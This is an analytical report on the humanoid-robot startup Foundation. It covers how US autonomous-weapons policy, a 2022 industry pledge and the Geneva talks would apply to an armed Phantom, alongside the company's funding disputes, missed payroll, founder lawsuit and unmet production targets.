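Foundation may not be able to keep its promise after a sale. In June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also reports a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Foundation could design Phantom to require approval for each shot, but the Pentagon would probably decide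 whether to keep that requirement.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called a US colonel who worked on defences against drones "simply wrong" for saying in 2021 that the directive required a human in the loop, meaning a person who authorises each attack. Many people believe the same thing, and The Next Web repeated the claim in its article about Foundation.

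The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a commander can exercise this judgement by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. The weapon can then select its own targets. The US government deliberately lets the meaning of "appropriate" vary with the weapon and the situation.

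Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from a person. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A general class of target does not count as a specific group. Marking three people on a screen therefore counts as selecting targets, but telling the robot to shoot anybody with a gun does not, because the robot then selects the targets.

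Both kinds of weapon need realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, a legal review, and clear ways for operators to switch functions on and off. They must also keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get more input.

### Whether an armed Phantom would need senior review

Some autonomous weapons need two further approvals. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before troops use it in operations, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

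Whether Phantom needs these approvals depends on what it is allowed to decide:

| Use of Phantom | Status under the 2023 directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies, with no weapon of its own | Outside the directive | No |
| Armed, with a person choosing each target and firing remotely | No autonomous mode | No |
| Armed, tracking people but firing only at those an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
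| Guarding an uncrewed vehicle by shooting down drones, under supervision | Autonomous, but exempt because the targets are equipment | No |
| Armed, with a mode for firing at people without approval in an emergency | Autonomous | Yes |
| Clearing a building and choosing whom to shoot | Autonomous | Yes |

Pathak's exception would put Phantom in the group that needs review. The directive covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a robot that almost always needed human permission would still need approval for its autonomous mode. Adding that mode later through a software update would also require a review.

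Foundation's known work is far from that point. The American pilot program covers only handling weapons, and formal development begins after a preliminary design review, which comes later than the research Foundation's partners are doing. So the absence of any announced review is no sign that the Pentagon has broken its rules.

It is hard to tell how strict the review is. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", although a law passed for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

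Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Duncan reported on 21 August that the work was still under way, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision, especially shorter testing and less room for human judgement (Gallego, 2026).

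The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review process into law. Its draft defence bill would require a way for operators to intervene, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Those records would help solve the problem of responsibility. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds.

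### The 2022 industry pledge

In October 2022 six robotics companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their advanced mobile robots or the software that runs them, or to help others do so, and said they would review customers' plans where possible. In the letter, they did not rule out military customers or object to weapons that governments already used.

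The pledge still appears to stand. In the summer of 2026, the BBC and The Washington Post both reported that other robot makers still refused to arm their machines, and no signatory seems to have withdrawn publicly. Foundation did not exist in 2022, when the pledge was made. Pathak told the BBC that it is dangerous for more companies not to follow Foundation's example.

The pledge is voluntary, though, and no outside body enforces it. A company also has limited control over a robot after selling it. The Pentagon has listed Unitree as a Chinese military company, which shows that American officials would place little reliance on the pledge, although it does not prove that Unitree broke it. The pledge's main effect is probably to delay the arming of humanoids, because an army that wants an armed one has to find a willing supplier or modify a robot without the maker's help.

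AI companies have made looser commitments. OpenAI announced in August that it would not support systems that use force "without appropriate levels of human authorization", Duncan reported. The Pentagon's directive also uses the flexible word "appropriate".

### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. About 90 states have called for a new legal instrument, and in November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations, The Next Web reported. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an outright ban. American officials argued in the convention talks that human judgement is often flawed too, and that a global standard should not "stigmatize" innovation.

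In November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start drafting international rules. Until then, a minority of countries, including the United States and Russia, had blocked a new legal instrument, according to The Next Web.

The convention works by consensus, so either country can still block a text. A binding agreement therefore looks unlikely in the next few years, and it would bind only the countries that joined. Foundation hopes to have robots with front-line troops in 2027, which is probably before any new rules could take effect. The rules might not apply to a Phantom that fires only at targets a person has selected, because the negotiations are about weapons that select their own targets.

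## Finances, production plans and other possible customers

Foundation hopes to scale up in 2027, but in late 2026 it could not reliably pay its roughly 80 employees. It has built fewer than 200 robots this year, though its founders had forecast at least 10,000. The founders have named the Department of Homeland Security and the Israeli military as possible customers, but neither has confirmed an order.

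### Money raised and money sought

In April, The Next Web put Foundation's total funding at roughly $21 million. Tribe Capital led the first $11 million, so about $10 million must have come later. Companies that track private investments disagree on the total. According to Robotics Press' *Humanoid Robotics Sector Funding Surge*, CB Insights lists $11 million, while Premier Alternatives reported $111 million and a valuation of $1.1 billion as of May 2025.

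The highest figure, $111 million, is hard to believe. If each employee cost $15,000 a month, including taxes and benefits, 80 employees would cost $1.2 million a month, and $111 million would pay them for more than seven years. The $15,000 is probably low for San Francisco engineers, and Foundation also had to buy parts, but with that much money it should not have run short of money for wages by August 2026.

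Foundation Future Industries' known investors include Tribe Capital, Eric Trump and Vosht Capital, which the company says is its largest investor. The size of their stakes is not public.

The $500 million Foundation sought was about 24 times everything it had raised. At a $3 billion valuation before the new money, investors would have received a seventh of the company. Some reports have since treated the valuation Foundation sought as established. IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal* (2026) said the company "has a $3 billion valuation", and Wilkins called it a $3.4 billion company. Foundation has announced no investment at either valuation.

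The search had lasted since at least January, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026). Potential investors worried about how Pathak governed the company, including its one-man board. By December he was looking for a bridge loan, which is short-term funding until a larger investment arrives, and $150 million from Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate with ties to the Trump family, Faisal reported. The US government can review foreign investments in companies with sensitive technology, which might delay that money.

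LeBlanc has claimed much more government funding than Pathak. *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels* (Even Chen, 2026) reports his claim that Foundation and a firm it acquired had received over $70 million in contracts and funding from the US military. That is almost three times the disputed $24 million and about 22 times the value of Boardwalk's known contracts. LeBlanc may have counted the ceilings of IHMC's contracts. If the company had received $70 million in cash, its trouble paying wages would be very hard to explain.

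### Unpaid wages

Most details about the missed wages come from CNBC, which relied on people with direct knowledge of the company. Economy Media reported that Foundation did not have enough money to pay staff on time in August, and that they waited about two days until an existing investor provided a bridge loan. Foundation last paid employees on time on 15 October. It missed the 30 October payday and still owed those wages on 14 November, when CNBC published its report.

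On 20 November, Foundation told staff in a Friday evening memo that their health coverage had ended, retroactively to October. Faisal's *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (2026) reports that the company offered coverage for November under COBRA, the federal rules that let people keep an employer's health plan by paying for it themselves, and promised to refund the premiums. Employees who accepted would have had to rely on a company that already owed them wages for the refund. Foundation blamed Rippling, which ran its payroll and benefits, but Rippling pointed to clients' own failure to meet those obligations.

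Foundation later paid a month of back wages, then missed the November payday for most workers. According to Maxwell (2026), in *SF Robotics Startup Founders Sue Each Other Over Millions*, a spokesperson confirmed delays in three pay periods and said the company had since paid two. That fits CNBC's account if employees are paid twice a month. The spokesperson also said all employees would eventually get what they were owed.

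LeBlanc's lawsuit alleges that Foundation owes vendors and other creditors around $7 million, a third of the money it is known to have raised. Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, sued Foundation in August for $1.25 million, Focal News reported.

Late payments had started well before the summer. Foundation fired its chief robotics engineer, Brandon Shrewsbury, in December 2025. In February its head of people told him by text message that Pathak had still not approved his payment, and in July Shrewsbury sought arbitration to recover $100,000 in severance and expenses. He is probably the Shrewsbury who worked on Boardwalk's NASA project, in which case Foundation fired someone who had done the research it bought.

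### The loan to Pathak

CNBC also reported that Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from Foundation, and people familiar with the matter said the money went toward a home. Economy Media's summary dates the loan to 2024, but the court documents cited by Focal News date it to August 2025. The later date fits better, because property records show that a company controlled by Pathak bought a $4.6 million property in Sausalito in October 2025.

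The loan equaled about 22% of Foundation's reported funding and would have covered almost four months of wages at $1.2 million a month. Pathak told employees that it had nothing to do with the cash shortage, and that he had put his own money into the company and took only a nominal salary. The loan may not have caused the shortage, since it was made more than a year before the missed October payday. But repaying it in full would have covered the late wages, and LeBlanc says that before he lost his job, he was pressing Pathak to do so.

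Foundation's lawyers say the loan was legal and that investors knew about it. LeBlanc says the company did not disclose it to investors. The loan agreement and the documents investors received could settle much of this dispute.

Federal law generally bars public companies from lending money to their executives, but Foundation is private. The arrangement is weak because Pathak approved the loan to himself as the only director, so no other director could question the interest rate, the repayment date or what would happen if he didn't pay.

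### The founders' dispute and the new board

Foundation accuses LeBlanc of using company money and staff to promote himself, his book and a competing robotics company. Maxwell reported that Foundation's lawyers cited more than $63,000 in charges over 16 days, including a $12,384 Airbnb stay and about $12,000 in airfare. They also say he charged $1.4 million without itemised receipts or a documented business purpose. LeBlanc denies the allegations. Missing receipts could mean misuse or bad bookkeeping, and $1.4 million in travel and other costs is not obviously excessive for a president selling robots to several governments.

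The two sides in the lawsuit also disagree about who was on the board. LeBlanc argues that Pathak could not fire him without the unanimous approval of the directors, including LeBlanc himself. According to CNBC, Pathak was the only director. On 30 November, Foundation fired the four Los Angeles employees who reported to LeBlanc, and Pathak said the work would move to San Francisco.

A week later the company announced two new directors. Dmitriy Chebotarev runs Vosht Capital, and Richie Mathews, an executive at a company called Joy, will oversee finance. Foundation also announced three special advisers but named only two: Matt Westbrook, a shareholder who spent 17 years in government, and Brian Hibbeln, the first director of the Pentagon's Special Capabilities Office.

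This is an improvement on a one-member board, and Chebotarev has a strong financial reason to watch the company's spending. However, Pathak owns most of the shares, so he can probably still choose most of the directors. When Chebotarev joined, he said the board was "unified in support" of Pathak. Mathews said he wanted to add independent directors. Hibbeln could help the company deal with the Pentagon, but Foundation announced no new money to pay for the work.

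### What happens to a research contract

A missed payday does not automatically end a federal contract. Before awarding a contract, an agency must find that the company has enough money to do the work or can get it. A company that cannot pay its staff would struggle to pass that test. Once work has started, the effect of a missed payday depends on the contract's payment terms.

Many small research awards have a fixed price, and the agency pays when the firm delivers a report or reaches a milestone. If engineers leave over unpaid wages, the firm may have nothing to deliver and so receive no payment. The contracting officer can then send a notice that normally gives the firm at least ten days to fix the problem, and can terminate the contract for default if it doesn't.

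IHMC's SquadBot contract works differently because the Navy reimburses IHMC's costs. Under this kind of contract, a contractor can normally bill for wages it owes but has not yet paid. Under the standard payment clause, it loses that right if it falls behind on paying the costs of the work. It must then pay the wages before billing for them, which a company without cash cannot do.

An agency can also withhold later funding, or end a contract for its own convenience and pay for the work already done. If the contractor files for bankruptcy, it must tell the contracting officer within five days. The government could bar a company from new contracts if there is evidence of fraud, though accusations between founders would not normally be enough.

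Boardwalk, a Florida subsidiary, should keep its contracts as long as it can still do the work. Public reports do not specify whether its staff were among those who missed their pay. Foundation could also sell Boardwalk to raise cash. The contracts would normally go with the business if it were sold whole, but transferring a contract alone would require the government's consent.

The work through IHMC depends less on Foundation. IHMC is responsible to the agency for its own prime contracts, so if Boardwalk failed, IHMC could do Boardwalk's share itself or hire someone else. Much of the research behind the $24 million figure could therefore continue without Foundation.

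### Production targets

In a 2025 interview in Koetsier's *Terminator?*, Pathak said there was "a non-zero chance" of meeting a plan for 100 robots that year, 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027, and called it "exceptionally hard". He expected to finish 2025 with over 40 robots. For 2026, he described building a couple of hundred in the first quarter, perhaps a thousand in the second, and about 5,000 in each of the last two.

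| Year | Founders' forecasts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100, later lowered to over 40 | No independent count |
| 2026 | 10,000, or a rate of 10,000 to 20,000 a year by December | Fewer than 200 built, according to a company source |
| 2027 | 40,000, or 50,000 in total; Focal News gives a later plan for 5,000 | None yet |

Maxwell reported that the figure of fewer than 200 comes from an unnamed source who spoke to NBC Bay Area. By that count, Foundation took a year to build what Pathak had expected in three months, and reached less than 2% of the 10,000 target.

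Going from 40 robots to 10,000 is a 250-fold increase, and going to 50,000 is a 1,250-fold increase. The Next Web mistakenly gave the 250-fold figure for the 50,000 target. That target may be a running total, since 10,000 robots in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027 add up to 50,000. Annual output would then still have to rise 1,000-fold, from 40 to 40,000.

Goldman Sachs projected that manufacturers would ship a total of 50,000 to 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Foundation's target for the year was equal to 10% to 20% of that total. By comparison, ARX Robotics, which makes much simpler ground vehicles, is expanding a new British plant to produce 1,800 a year.

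In July Pathak planned to open a factory in October that could build 5,000 Phantoms a year and another in early 2027 that could build 50,000, according to *Chief Designer*, a Simplify job listing that includes company news. Foundation mentioned neither factory in its December announcement. Foundation also described Cortex II, the software meant to make the MK-2 a capable worker, as coming next, so the robot appears to have launched before that software was ready.

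Foundation ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro for its 100-robot plan, or about $22,000 per robot if the order covered all 100. At that price, components for 10,000 robots would cost $220 million, ten times the company's reported funding. Baro probably supplied only some of the parts, which would make the full cost higher, but large orders usually bring prices down.

Selling 200 robots from the 2026 output at $150,000 each would have brought in $30 million, more than Foundation had raised from investors. Pathak told the Wall Street Journal that the company had rolled out around ten robots. Most of the others were probably still held by the company, on lease, or with customers who had not paid the full price.

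### What $24 million could buy

At about $150,000 each, $24 million would buy 160 MK-1s. Foundation has also offered the robot for $100,000 a year, so the same money could lease 240 of them for one year. Buying becomes cheaper than leasing after 18 months, though an army might prefer to lease if a better model will soon replace the robot.

Even Chen cites a Reuters report that the company sells robots to the US military for about $300,000 each. At that price, $24 million would buy 80 robots. None of the contracts described in public records is an order for finished Phantoms, so it is unclear which sales the $300,000 price refers to.

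A research contract mainly pays for staff time and tests, and perhaps a few prototypes. If each employee costs $15,000 per month, $24 million would pay Foundation's whole workforce for 20 months. The $1.26 million that the Navy had committed to SquadBot would cover about one month, and that money belongs to IHMC. Boardwalk's $3.22 million in contracts would cover less than three months.

The missed wages are therefore more consistent with the smaller figures in the federal records than with $24 million of new income. They do not prove that the $24 million contract did not exist, because a company with a large contract can still run out of cash while waiting for payment.

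### Homeland Security

Only Pathak has publicly confirmed talks with the Department of Homeland Security. The department said in August that it had no pilot or active prime contract with Foundation. Both statements can be true, because officials meet with many companies they never buy from.

Placing even one robot on every mile of the US-Mexico border would take about 1,950 robots, nearly ten times as many as Foundation built this year. More would be needed to fill in for robots that are charging or broken.

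### Israel's military

The evidence for talks with Israel also comes mostly from one founder. LeBlanc told the Financial Times that he met senior officers of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) in September and toured tunnels in Gaza with an MK-1. According to Even Chen, LeBlanc said the company was in direct talks with the IDF chief of staff about supplying up to 1,000 robots to scan tunnels, spot tripwires and disarm booby traps. The IDF referred questions to Israel's Defence Ministry, which declined to comment.

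Other reports made the deal sound more certain. The Telegraph reported that Israel was expected to buy up to 1,000 robots. On 8 December Wilkins wrote of a "decision" to send them to Gaza, although the WIRED report he cited said discussions about the MK-2 were continuing. Neither side has announced an agreement.

LeBlanc has twice corrected exaggerated claims about Foundation, once about General Motors and once about Ukraine, so his account deserves some weight. But he gave it while the company badly needed investors, and no Israeli official has confirmed the tunnel visit. Even if it took place, the visit would be weak evidence that the robot can do the job. Tunnels block radio signals, which makes teleoperation difficult, and the MK-1 cannot get up if it falls.

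An Israeli order for 1,000 robots would be worth $150 million at the lower reported price and $300 million at the higher one. It could rescue the company if Israel paid a large deposit. Foundation would probably need an American export licence, and it has just fired the founder who described leading the talks. At this year's rate of production, building the robots would take more than five years.
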